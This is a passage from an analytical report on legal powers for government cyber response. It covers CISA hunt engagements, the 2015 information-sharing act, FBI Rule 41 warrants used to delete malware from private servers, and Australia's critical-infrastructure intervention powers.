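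A hunt team that records readable traffic would ordinarily also rely on employees' consent, obtained through a login banner, as with a CyberSentry sensor. CISA publishes guidance for private companies on writing these banners. The Wiretap Act's exception for computer trespassers is a poor fit because a hunt begins before anyone knows whether there is a trespasser.

### What the company hands over

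In a typical engagement, the team reviews logs, analyzes network traffic and examines individual computers, according to DHS's *EIS Communiqué* (2018), a newsletter for election officials. In an incident response, the team may also study how the company has divided its network and configured its main devices. The team can work on site or remotely, and usually delivers a report within 30 to 60 days.

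A company's first actions after a suspected break-in can preserve or destroy the evidence. In another guide for election officials, CISA (2020) asked victims to save all their host and network logs, leave compromised machines running and, if they could, capture the machines' memory and make disk images. It advised against resetting passwords immediately, because an intruder probably has several and will switch to another. Similarly, if defenders block the intruder's server too early, the intruder may move to one they don't know about.

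CISA and USCG (2025) list the kinds of tools the team used in the 2025 hunt, including tools for hosts, networks and industrial control systems, but not the data the company supplied. The findings show that the team read scripts and production servers' configuration files, and tested connections from an ordinary employee's account. The team evidently also had access to the company's central log system. The advisory doesn't mention disk images or packet captures, so it is unclear whether the team took any.

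### What the hunt found

The most serious finding was that the company's authorized scripts had created a few administrator accounts on many workstations, with identical passwords that never expired. The scripts contained the passwords in plain text, so anyone who could read a script could take control of every workstation with that account.

The team demonstrated this in a test the company had explicitly approved. It logged in to one workstation with a password from a script and opened a remote connection to a second. The second machine displayed a warning that someone else was logged in and that continuing would disconnect them, which confirmed that the account worked remotely.

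The company had invited the team to look for intruders, which mostly means observing. With these passwords, the team could also have copied files from many workstations or changed their settings. Only the company's permission and the team's discipline limited what it did.

A sensor would probably not have found the passwords, because they were stored in files. CyberSentry's sensors once detected unencrypted logins on a partner's network, but those credentials were crossing a link that CISA was monitoring.

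The team also tested whether someone could reach the industrial equipment from the office network. It used a standard account on an ordinary workstation to connect through port 21, normally used for file transfer, to a system in the part of the network reserved for supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), the computers from which operators monitor and control physical processes. The team did not report sending any commands to the equipment. Responders can use such tests to find an open path before anyone has used it, while flow records can reveal the path only after it has been used.

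The company had designated several machines as gateways to its SCADA and ventilation systems, but they lacked the extra security and monitoring that such gateways need. The team also found weak settings on production servers for encrypted connections, databases and password length.

The team could not complete its hunt plan, partly because of gaps in the company's logs. Workstations did not send their Windows logs to the central system, and Windows was not recording the full text of commands. The company also hadn't kept its logs long enough for the team to study past activity properly. These gaps kept the team from checking whether anyone had misused the shared administrator accounts.

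CISA's failure to find an intruder is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. A careful intruder can often avoid triggering alarms by using valid accounts and the tools built into Windows. CISA acknowledged that it could not search thoroughly for these methods because logs were missing and there was no baseline for normal behavior. An internal sensor makes its own recordings, so it might have filled part of the gap, but only from the day it was installed.

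### What CISA published

The advisory is 19 pages long, and much of it is advice for other companies. CISA and the Coast Guard coordinated it with the company and left out the company's name, location and size, and the dates of the hunt. Bryan Cunningham, president of Liberty Defense, said the advisory had too little detail to identify the organization, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, Coast Guard Hunt Engagement Offer Path to Protect Critical Infrastructure* (2025).

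The Coast Guard's involvement suggests a port or shipping company, because its cyber teams serve the marine transportation sector. The advisory doesn't confirm this.

Anonymity protects the company from embarrassment and from attackers who might exploit the same weaknesses. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company has fixed them.

### A simulated attack for comparison

CISA sometimes tests a network by breaking into it. Its *Cybersecurity Advisory* on a SILENTSHIELD assessment describes one such exercise at a federal agency. In the first phase, a team of CISA staff got in through a known flaw in an unpatched web server. The team later worked with the agency's defenders and system administrators on the strengths and weaknesses it had found, to help them get better at detecting unfamiliar threats.

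The 2025 hunters were looking for traces of someone else's activity and depended on the company's logs to find them. The SILENTSHIELD team knew what it had done and when, so it could check which of its actions the defenders had noticed. Neither a sensor nor an ordinary hunt can provide this check. If a sensor raises no alert, its operator cannot tell whether the network is clean or the sensor has missed something.

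The exercise also required more trust than a hunt. The agency allowed CISA to exploit flaws in working systems, while the company in the 2025 case approved one controlled login test.

### Retention and sharing

The 2012 privacy assessment for DHS's National Cybersecurity Protection System gives the most detailed public account of how the department handles material from outside organizations. An organization can voluntarily submit a hard drive, phone or other device for forensic examination. Analysts examine a copy on a closed network and remove personal information unless it relates to a cyber threat. According to DHS, they overwrite or redact the information they remove but do not wipe every trace of it from storage devices.

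In 2012 DHS had no approved schedule for destroying these records and had to keep them indefinitely on encrypted tapes. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* later listed packet captures and digital media analysis as temporary records, which an agency eventually destroys. The National Archives has also approved a schedule for the system's master files.

The Coast Guard's cyber teams store raw data from their missions on a separate network, under a records schedule approved in July 2026, according to the National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2026). The missions also produce technical reports and "field intelligence reports". A joint hunt could therefore leave a company's data with two agencies, each with its own rules on when to destroy it.

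DHS can also share what it learns with other agencies. Under the 2012 procedures, it notifies law enforcement or intelligence agencies, which could include the FBI or the NSA, of incidents relevant to their work. It does not give a reporting person's contact details to anyone outside DHS without that person's permission, and a senior official must approve in writing any release of personal information to outsiders. The assessment does not describe a similar right for the victim company to block the sharing of technical details.

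The FBI says in a poster for companies that it shares information about cybercriminals with federal partners that need it, such as CISA, and does not seek information for regulatory purposes. This separation from regulators is harder to maintain when the Coast Guard joins a hunt, because the Coast Guard regulates ports and ships and also belongs to the intelligence community. A regulator can then receive information without one agency sending it to another.

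A company may also worry that competitors or journalists will request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 659 requires CISA to safeguard cybersecurity information against unauthorized disclosure, but its provisions on hunt teams contain no specific exemption from such requests. The 2015 information-sharing act exempts threat indicators. The older Critical Infrastructure Information Act can exempt other sensitive material, but only if the company follows the required procedures and DHS validates the submission. For other records, CISA could try to use the general exemption for confidential commercial information.

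### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act because companies feared that monitoring their networks or telling the government about attacks would expose them to lawsuits. The act lets a private company monitor its own systems, and those of another organization that consents in writing, for cybersecurity purposes. This authority applies despite other laws, including the Wiretap Act, which might otherwise restrict such monitoring.

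The act lets a company record its own traffic to look for an intruder, but it does not give the government the same authority over private networks. A CISA team making the same recording would still need consent or another legal basis.

Companies may share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government and with each other. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as an attacker's server address, a vulnerability or a method of getting past a security control. It can also describe the harm an attack caused, including what kind of information the attacker stole. The stolen files and complete disk images generally do not qualify, although an analyst may extract many indicators from a disk image.

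Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In a fraudulent email, for example, the sender's address may help others recognize the attack, but the name of the employee who received it usually doesn't. The word "knows" limits this duty considerably, because a company does not have to investigate every name or address. Federal agencies have a similar duty before they pass indicators on.

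CISA's *Non-Federal Entity Guidance* (2024) distinguishes sharing indicators through the DHS system from sharing them with federal agencies by other means. A company generally has to use the DHS system to be protected from lawsuits over indicators it sends to the government, but the exemption from public records requests applies either way. The company may therefore have less protection if it gives a list of addresses to a responder in a conference room than if it submits the same list through DHS.

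DHS shares the indicators it receives with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and the FBI is part of the Justice Department, so both can receive the indicators without a new request to the company.

The government may use the indicators for:

- cybersecurity, including identifying a threat, its source or a vulnerability;
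- responding to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism;
- preventing or investigating serious threats to minors, including sexual exploitation;
- investigating and prosecuting crimes that arise from the threats of death or serious harm above, as well as identity theft, certain kinds of fraud, computer crime, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

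The last category extends the act beyond cybersecurity. If a company reports an attacker's server, the FBI can use the report to prosecute the attacker for stealing trade secrets, but not to investigate an ordinary tax offense.

Regulators cannot use indicators shared under the act to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through an enforcement action, but they can use the indicators to develop or carry out cybersecurity rules. If several water utilities reported the same vulnerability, a regulator with power over their cybersecurity might require all utilities to fix it. The restriction also doesn't stop a regulator from finding the vulnerability in its own inspection.

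### Its status in December 2026

The act is in force as of early December 2026 but is due to expire on December 11. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since extended it through short-term funding bills. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

Members of both parties want a long renewal of the information sharing law. The House version of the annual defense bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has refused to allow a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies. A change in the committee's leadership in 2027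 could end the deadlock, but the law expires before then.

The uncertainty seems to have had only a modest effect so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told reporters he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the act's uncertain status might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But Daniel represents companies that already share, so he may see less of the effect on those that never joined.

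Daniel also suggested updating the act for AI. He thought the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed, but wanted them to mention threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

If the act lapses again, information that companies shared while it was in force remains protected. New sharing would not have the same immunity from lawsuits or exemption from public records requests unless Congress restored those protections retroactively. CISA could still conduct hunts by invitation, because section 659 does not expire with the act, but the company's lawyers might want to share less.

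### An unrelated violation

Suppose a CISA analyst is searching a chemical company's shared drive for files that contain passwords. One result is a spreadsheet that contains a password and two columns of wastewater readings, labeled "actual" and "reported". The reported figures are much lower. The company appears to have lied to an environmental regulator, which may be a crime. Can the analyst tell the regulator?

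The 2015 act probably doesn't prevent agencies from using the wastewater readings in an environmental case. The readings don't describe a cyber threat, so they are not indicators, and the act's limits on use don't apply to them. For data that are indicators, the act's restriction on regulators protects only lawful activities, but its list of permitted uses would still exclude most environmental cases.

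The company would also have trouble relying on the Critical Infrastructure Information Act. It would need to have submitted the spreadsheet under that law's procedures, and it would have to argue that false pollution figures concern the security of infrastructure. Even if it succeeded, the law would restrict use of the information in civil cases but still let the government use it in a criminal investigation.

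Section 659 requires CISA to follow laws that protect privacy and civil liberties, but it does not specifically forbid a referral to another agency. DHS's rule on deleting personal information may not prevent one either, because a column of wastewater readings might not identify anyone.

The Fourth Amendment offers the company more protection. When someone consents to a search, courts ask what a reasonable person would have understood the consent to cover. A search for passwords can reasonably include opening a file that contains one. If the analyst then searches the drive for more falsified readings, that probably exceeds the company's consent, and investigators would need a warrant or new permission.

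The government might argue that the first spreadsheet was in plain view. The plain-view doctrine lets officers use evidence they come across during a lawful search if its incriminating nature is immediately apparent. Two columns of numbers may not meet that test without further investigation, though the labels in this example make it fairly easy to meet. Courts have disagreed about how to apply the doctrine to computers, where a broad search can put almost every file in view.

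None of this clearly requires the analyst to report the spreadsheet. The main statute on referring suspected crimes to the Justice Department concerns offenses by government employees, not by private companies. CISA also has a practical reason to be cautious about reporting, because companies would be less likely to invite its teams if they thought a hunt might lead to a pollution case. But a policy of discretion protects companies less than a legal ban would, because the agency could change it.

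An FBI agent would face a similar question. The FBI says it does not "search for unrelated activity" when it investigates an intrusion, but that statement doesn't cover what an agent may do with something found by accident. If a Coast Guard analyst found evidence of an illegal discharge into a harbor, the analyst's own agency might be responsible for enforcing the law.

The company's best protection is to decide before the hunt what the team can open. It could exclude the shared drive, give the team an account without access to it, or have its own staff run the searches and pass on only the relevant results. Each option would make the hunt less thorough. If the company had excluded the drive in this example, the analyst would also have missed the password, which an intruder might have found.

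## FBI warrants to enter private servers without the owner's consent

In April 2021, a federal court in Houston allowed the FBI to copy and delete malicious files on hundreds of privately owned email servers before telling the owners. A company can refuse a CISA hunt or limit what the team opens, but it can do neither once a judge has issued a warrant. The FBI has since entered home computers and routers in similar ways, and in 2026 it also changed routers' settings. It has taken very little data from each machine.

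### The Microsoft Exchange operation

Many organizations run their own email servers with Microsoft's Exchange software. In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese government used previously unknown flaws in Exchange to break into these servers. They installed web shells, small files that let someone on the internet send commands to a server. On March 2, Microsoft described the attacks, and other hackers soon began exploiting the same flaws. According to press reports, hackers compromised at least 60,000 customers worldwide.

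Microsoft's patch closed the flaws but did not remove web shells already installed. The FBI and CISA urged owners to check their servers, but a March 31 scan found that many of the web shells the FBI knew about were still there. An FBI agent told the court that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove them. The files were hard to find because they had unique names and locations, and some owners lacked the technical skill to remove them.

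The warrant papers became public with a motion by two federal prosecutors, Lowery and McIntyre (2021), *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents*. The papers show that the FBI planned to enter the servers the same way the hackers had. Agents would access each web shell with its password, save a copy of the file as evidence, and then send a command through the web shell to delete the file from the server. The FBI had tested this on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code.

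The warrant listed the web shells by their locations on particular servers. It allowed the FBI to copy and delete those files, but not to copy any other content, take any physical property or alter how the servers worked. It did not separately forbid agents from looking at other files, though they had no reason to open anyone's mail as part of the procedure.

These limits were legal rather than technical. The hackers had used their access to steal the contents of mailboxes and address books, and an agent with the same access could probably have read them too.

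The FBI had 14 days from April 9 to carry out the operation, and could do so at any hour. It could wait until May 9 to notify the owners, or until the need for secrecy ended, if that came sooner. The Justice Department announced the operation on April 13. The FBI then emailed owners whose contact details were public. According to the Justice Department, the FBI asked companies likely to have the other owners' details, such as internet providers, to pass on the notice.

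In a statement quoted in Engadget's *The FBI got a court order to delete backdoors*, the department said the operation had not patched the servers or searched for other hacking tools, so the owners still had to do both. An intruder who had already used a web shell to install a second back door would still have had access. Deleting the web shell would also have removed a visible clue to the break-in, which made the notice to the owner more important.

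### Rule 41 and the five-district condition

Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41 governs how federal agents get search warrants. Under the rule, judges could generally authorize searches only in their own districts. This was a problem for investigations of botnets, networks of infected computers that someone controls remotely, because the computers could be in all 94 districts. The Justice Department asked for a change in 2013, and the resulting amendment, Rule 41(b)(6), took effect in December 2016.

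The rule lets a judge in a district where activities related to a crime may have occurred authorize remote searches outside that district. It applies when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or when hackers have damaged many computers. The FBI used the provision on damaged computers, 41(b)(6)(B), for the Exchange servers. It has three conditions:

- the investigation concerns a violation of section 1030(a)(5) of title 18, which prohibits damaging computers through hacking;
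- the computers are "protected computers" that someone has damaged without authorization;
- they are in five or more judicial districts.

The condition about damage is easy to meet. Federal law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, and the FBI agent told the court that installing a web shell was enough. "Protected computers" include those used in interstate commerce or communication, which covers almost any computer connected to the internet. The agent relied on public registration records and the approximate locations of internet addresses to show that the servers were in at least five districts, and named eight, including Massachusetts and Idaho.

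The five-district condition does not protect a company whose computers are all in one district. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that prosecutors can use the rule's other provisions for a target in a single district. The rule also sets no limit on the number of computers.

The government still has to show probable cause to believe that the computers contain evidence of a crime or something used to commit one, but it does not have to suspect the owner. A web shell on a victim's server meets the test because hackers use it to commit the crime.

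The FBI had already used the rule to fight malware before the Exchange operation. In 2017, it used the rule to redirect computers in the Kelihos botnet to a server it controlled, which cut them off from the criminals. An FBI agent's February 2021 warrant application, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (Newman, 2021), concerned computers infected with the Emotet malware and contained much the same ban on copying other content.

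### PlugX and later operations

In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware called PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, many of them in homes. The department said the Chinese government had paid a hacking group to develop this version, which could steal files from infected machines.

PlugX was programmed to contact a particular server for instructions, and French police had gained access to that server, so the FBI did not have to find each infected computer in advance. When a computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French police could ask for its internet address. If the computer was in the United States, they sent it PlugX's built-in command to delete itself.

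The warrant described a method of identifying computers instead of listing them. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search*, the bureau did not seek to collect content or alter anything except the malware and related files, and the command did not affect legitimate files when the bureau tested it.

At least 45,000 US internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, roughly ten times the number of computers and networks in the announcement. One computer can use several addresses over time, so the FBI did not necessarily miss nine out of ten infections. But an infected computer that didn't contact the server during the operation would have kept its malware.

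The FBI obtained nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. In the last application, it asked to delay notice until January 11, 2025, so an owner whose computer it had cleaned in August may have waited more than four months to find out. The FBI sent the notices through internet providers because for most owners it had only IP addresses.

An operation in April 2026 made more extensive changes. Russian military intelligence had altered the settings of TP-Link routers so that some requests for websites went to servers it controlled, which let it steal passwords and emails from people using the routers. The Justice Department said the FBI sent commands to compromised US routers to collect evidence of the Russian activity, restore legitimate settings and block the way the intruders had got in.

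The routers were in more than 23 states, but the department did not say how many there were. It said the FBI had not collected users' content or disrupted the routers' normal functions, and that owners could reverse the changes. Even so, the FBI was reconfiguring working equipment, whereas in the Exchange operation it had deleted the web shells and left the repairs to the owners.

The most recent operation targeted Gootloader, malware that criminals used to gain access for ransomware attacks. In November 2026, the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced that investigators had, with court authorization, removed the malware from more than 100 servers, including some that hosted WordPress websites. They also seized US domain names. Days later, the FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial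 Access* (2026) reported over 1,000 infected WordPress sites as of October. One server can host many sites, so it is unclear what share of the infections the operation removed.

The number of machines rose from hundreds in the Exchange case to thousands with PlugX, then fell to just over 100 servers with Gootloader. But the FBI has still widened the scope of its operations by moving from business servers to equipment in people's homes, operating under successive warrants for months, and beginning to change device settings. None of the published terms suggest that it has begun collecting owners' documents or messages.

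### The debate over removal without consent

Only the government appears before the judge when it applies for a warrant. The same is normally true of physical searches, but people usually find out at the time if the police are searching their office. The owner of an Exchange server could not tell the judge that deleting the file might disrupt the business, or offer to remove it themselves.

Owners also have difficulty objecting afterward. A criminal defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but these owners were victims whom the government was not prosecuting. An owner could sue, but the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* reports a concern that immunity for officials would let courts dismiss such cases without deciding whether the search was constitutional.

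Critics of the 2016 amendment also objected that it requires only "reasonable efforts" to notify owners of a remote search. The committee that drafted it replied that agents cannot always notify people in person after a physical search either, and that they may delay notice only where a statute allows it. That reply depends on agents following the rules. *Government Hacking*, a Yale Law Journal article, reviewed unsealed court filings and found that the government's compliance with procedural requirements, which include notice, was "spotty".

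In *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (2024), Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence privacy official, accepts that the operations have been useful but thinks a search warrant is the wrong way to authorize them. He points out that a magistrate judge decides whether there is probable cause, not whether the operation will work or what could go wrong. He also worries that the government could use the same reasoning to delete other code or data it considers illegal, such as file-sharing software. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only malware removal, lets judges get independent technical advice, and requires the government to report the results.

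A related objection is that Rule 41 exists to gather evidence. Schwarz, a former Justice Department cybercrime prosecutor, argues in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* that copying nearly the same file from more than 100 servers adds little to an investigation, so the real purpose of the Exchange operation was to clean the servers. His argument applies even more strongly to PlugX, because the steps listed in that warrant delete the malware without saving a copy. But it does not show that the warrants were unlawful, because the rule also allows agents to seize things used to commit a crime.

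In the Exchange case, the Justice Department argued that the danger was urgent and that the FBI sought to remove only web shells it had already identified. Hackers could have used any of them to install more malware. The FBI agent told the court that if the FBI warned owners first, the hackers might alter the web shells before it could delete them. *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help*, a commentary on the legal website Just Security, compares the web shells to armed bombs on private property, which the police would defuse without waiting for the owner. It also urges the government to publish guidelines for when it will conduct such operations again.

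Before the Rule 41 amendment took effect, the Justice Department had defended it on narrower grounds. Leslie Caldwell, who then led the department's Criminal Division, wrote in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants* that the amendment only determined which judge could hear a warrant application, and that indiscriminate surveillance of victims' computers would remain illegal.

The argument that the operation was narrow is convincing for Exchange, where the judge had a list of files and the FBI had tested the deletion. Its urgency is harder to assess. More than five weeks passed between Microsoft's report and the warrant, and the FBI could have used some of that time to email owners whose addresses were public. The argument for urgency is weaker for PlugX, which the FBI had observed since 2012 and spent months removing.

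Asking owners first doesn't always work, because some never act. In 2011, the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of computers infected with malware called Coreflood, and the providers alerted their customers. Edgar writes that the number of infected US machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. Voluntary notice can evidently do a lot, although the FBI also sent infected machines a shutdown command, which may explain part of the drop. Even then, tens of thousands may have remained infected.

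### Many machines, very little of each

These operations gave the FBI much more power to change machines than to see what was on them. It received a copy of the web shell and confirmation that the file was still there from an Exchange server, and an internet address and little else from a computer with PlugX. This information would not show what the hackers had stolen or where else they had gone in the owner's network. By contrast, CyberSentry's analysts can study a company's internal traffic for months, but they leave it to the company to make any changes.

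A warrant gave the FBI legal permission to enter the computers, but the FBI also needed a technical means of entry. For Exchange it used the hackers' web shells, and for PlugX it used the server that controlled the malware. Neither method would have worked on a computer that nobody had infected.

The narrow limits come from what the FBI asked for in each case. Rule 41 does not restrict remote searches to malware, and the forfeiture laws behind the Colonial warrant did not limit the FBI to one bitcoin address. With probable cause, the FBI could ask to copy logs or documents from a company's server, and the judge would have to decide how much of the server the warrant covered.

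## Australia's powers to require monitoring software and to step in

The Australian government can order some companies to install software that sends information about their computers to an intelligence agency. During a serious cyberattack, it can also have that agency work directly on a company's machines. It can use either power without the company's consent, which CyberSentry requires, or a judge's approval, which the FBI needs for its warrants.

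The agency is the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which collects foreign intelligence and helps defend Australian networks, much as the NSA does in the United States. The *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, published on the Federal Register of Legislation, sets out the powers as they stood in April 2025. According to the Register, a newer version took effect on June 4, 2026. It may differ in places.

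### Who the act covers

The act originally covered four classes of assets. In December 2021, Parliament extended it to 22 classes in 11 sectors and added the powers to respond to cyber incidents, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The sectors include energy, water, health care, food, and data storage or processing. That last sector is broad enough to include any commercial service that uses computers to process data, which on a plain reading covers a company that sells access to an AI model over the internet.

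Most of the act's duties, however, apply only to a narrower category called a "critical infrastructure asset". A data center qualifies if its operator knowingly uses it mainly to handle "business critical data" for Australian governments or for companies that run other critical infrastructure. Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to run a critical asset. A data center in Sydney where an AI model mostly answered consumers' questions would not qualify.

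The home affairs minister could still declare the data center critical. The minister can do this privately if an asset relates to one of the 11 sectors and is critical to the country's stability, defense or national security, and if public knowledge of its status would put any of those at risk. Equipment outside Australia does not count as critical infrastructure, with narrow exceptions for satellites and undersea cables. The act could therefore cover a copy of a model's weights on servers in Sydney, but the American data center where the developer trained the model could not become critical infrastructure.

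The act does not explicitly mention AI services. Slay's *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) found broad support among companies and other interested groups for adding AI services and the largest cloud providers to the act. Slay recommended that the Department of Home Affairs examine the risks from AI, but did not propose a specific rule.

### Systems of national significance

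Since April 2022, the minister has been able to declare a critical infrastructure asset a "system of national significance". The minister has to consider how much serious damage to the asset would harm the country, and which other critical assets are connected with it. The operator normally has 28 days to comment on a proposed declaration and can request a review once a year after the declaration is made.

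These declarations are also private, and disclosing one is generally an offense, but the government publishes totals. In September 2023 it added 87 systems, bringing the total to 168, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protecting Australia’s critical infrastructure assets* (2023). They were in energy, communications, transport, finance, and data storage or processing.

The secretary of Home Affairs, the department's top civil servant, can order the operator of such a system to write an incident response plan, hold a cybersecurity exercise or test the system for vulnerabilities. If the operator doesn't do the test or seems unable to, the secretary can send government officers, who may be ASD staff, to do it instead. The operator must then give them access to its premises and computers. By contrast, CISA's team could test the US infrastructure operator in the 2025 advisory only because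 the company had agreed to it.

The first two powers in this table apply only to systems of national significance. The other three apply during serious incidents and can cover any critical infrastructure asset.

| Power | Trigger | Approval | Time limit | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to report system information | The company is able to prepare the reports | Secretary | 12 months, renewable | Personal information |
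| Order to install reporting software | The company is unable to prepare the reports | Secretary | 12 months, renewable | Personal information |
| Direction to hand over information | A serious incident | Minister, then secretary | 20 days, renewable | Interception and access to protected communications |
| Direction to act | A serious incident that the company cannot or will not handle | Minister approves the exact direction | 20 days, renewable | Giving information to the secretary; attacking the intruder |
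| Intervention by ASD | A serious cyber incident that directions would not resolve | Minister, with the prime minister and defense minister | 20 days, renewable | Interception and access to protected communications; attacking the intruder |

### Reports and reporting software

The secretary can require a company to send reports to ASD at regular intervals or whenever a particular event occurs, such as an unexpected server shutdown. According to Slay, ASD uses the reports to build a "near real-time threat picture". The secretary can require them even if there has been no attack, as long as the information concerns the operation of a computer and could help in deciding whether to use a power under the act.

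The ban on personal information limits these reports considerably. A log of which employee opened which file would usually identify people, so the company would have to leave out the names or the whole log. Trade secrets have no similar protection. An AI company might have to report how many machines a system uses and what software they run. The government probably could not require a copy of the model's weights, because the copy would not help it decide whether to intervene.

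The secretary can order a company to install software only if the company would be technically unable to prepare the reports itself, so a large AI developer or cloud provider with its own security staff could probably avoid such an order. A company that receives an order must install the program, maintain it and take all reasonable steps to keep the computer connected to the internet so that the program works. The program's purpose must be to collect the permitted information and send it to ASD.

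Before issuing either kind of order, the secretary must consult the company and consider the cost and whether the order is proportionate. The company has to comply as far as it can, and faces a civil penalty if it does not. Prosecutors cannot use the data from the software as evidence against the company, although the act does not expressly stop investigators from treating the data as a lead. The rule on evidence is clearer than the US laws that might apply if a CISA analyst came across falsified pollution records.

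Compulsory software could make a network less secure. The SolarWinds intruders put a back door into thousands of networks through one trusted program. If ASD placed one program on many of the country's most important systems, an intruder who tampered with its updates might reach all of them. The duty to keep the computer online could also weaken a machine that the company had deliberately isolated. The software provisions do not give a company the right to inspect the program's code, though the company could raise concerns when the secretary consults it.

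Supporters of strong government powers can argue that the powers are meant for exceptional cases. Slay describes intervention as a last resort, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills' *Demystifying Australia's recent Security of Critical Infrastructure Act reforms* uses the same phrase for the information-gathering and direction powers. This defense is weaker for the monitoring software, because the secretary can order it without an incident and renew the order every year, and even a rarely used program can have a security flaw.

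### Directions during an incident

The incident powers originally covered only cyber incidents. The Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) summarizes a 2024 bill that proposed extending them to all serious incidents, and the April 2025 version of the act includes that change. Companies must report a major cyberattack within 12 hours, so ASD is likely to hear of one early.

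To use these powers, the minister must personally be satisfied that:

- an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and affects or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset;
- it could seriously harm Australia's stability, defense or national security, or it relates to a declared national emergency;
- no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

The minister can then authorize the secretary to demand information. The secretary decides which companies to ask and what to ask for, but each demand must be proportionate and technically feasible. Unlike the routine reports, these demands can cover personal information. They cannot require a company to break the laws on intercepting communications, opening stored messages or disclosing protected telecommunications data.

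A power like this might have helped CISA while it waited for technical details from Colonial Pipeline, but not with details that Colonial and Mandiant had yet to discover.

A direction to act goes further because it lets the government tell a company how to run its systems, for example by ordering a data center to disconnect a compromised server. The minister must first conclude that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The company normally gets 24 hours to comment on a draft, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. Anyone who disobeys without having taken all reasonable steps to comply commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

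The minister can also direct one company to give specified personal information to another, if the minister responsible for privacy law agrees. After a theft of customer records, for instance, this could let banks watch the affected accounts for fraud.

### Intervention by ASD

ASD can intervene only in a cyber incident, and only if directions to the company would not be a practical and effective response. The company must also be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. The prime minister and defense minister must both agree. They can do so orally, but a written record must be made within 48 hours.

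ASD may do only what the minister has specified, but the minister can choose from a long list. It includes:

- accessing or modifying computers and changing how they work;
- copying, altering or deleting data and programs;
- installing software needed to analyze a system;
- connecting computers to a network or disconnecting them;
- taking computers away.

ASD staff can enter business premises to do this. If the company refuses, police can use reasonable force against property to get the staff in, but the act does not authorize force against people. ASD must return computers when it no longer needs them or when the request expires, whichever comes first.

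The provisions on intervention have no exception for personal information or trade secrets. If intruders broke into an AI company's servers in Australia, the minister could in principle authorize ASD to copy the weights of the company's model. The copying would have to be necessary and proportionate, which would often be hard to show, since investigators can usually trace a theft through logs. Copying would be easier to justify if ASD suspected that the intruders had altered the model. The rule on returning computers does not require ASD to delete copied data, though other rules might.

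When an incident affects a critical asset, the minister can authorize action on other assets that relate to one of the 11 sectors, even if those assets are not critical themselves. If an attacker used a compromised AI service to get into an electricity network, ASD might therefore be able to work on the AI company's computers as well as the network's.

In Australia, ministers make the decision, but they normally have to let the company comment first, whereas an American judge considering an FBI warrant hears only from the government. Most of the independent oversight in Australia comes afterward. The inspector-general of intelligence and security receives a copy of the authorization within 48 hours, and ASD's director-general must report to ministers on what the agency did and how well it worked. The secretary must also describe every direction and intervention request to Parliament's intelligence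 committee.

### The record of use

The secretary must report each year on the operation of the act, and the minister presents the report to Parliament. The report must include the number of new systems of national significance and the number of times the minister authorized each of the three incident powers. These totals are supposed to be public, even though the identity of a declared system may be secret.

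The reporting rules require one combined total for orders to report system information and orders to install software, so the secretary could comply without revealing whether any company has had to install ASD's program.

Some of the milder obligations are in use. Hansford, who headed the government's infrastructure security center, said it had imposed incident response planning on most systems of national significance, Cyber Daily reported. His statement does not show whether ASD has also received system reports from them or run software on their computers. The annual totals are the best place to check whether ministers have ever authorized an intervention.

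Submissions to Slay's review asked for a review after each use of the government's assistance powers and for more openness about the exceptional ones. Participants also complained that the government rarely enforced the act, and some said it was easier to pay a fine than to comply. If they are right, a company might refuse to install the software and risk the civil penalty, but it would have more reason to obey a direction to act, because refusing one is a crime.

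### Other countries and proposed changes

Slay compared Australia with Singapore, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and concluded that Australia and Singapore had the strongest intervention powers. Singapore's cybersecurity commissioner can take over systems in an emergency. The UK and the EU rely more on supervising companies and checking compliance. Canada has proposed strong powers to direct companies, but its bill had not become law when Slay finished the review in early 2026.

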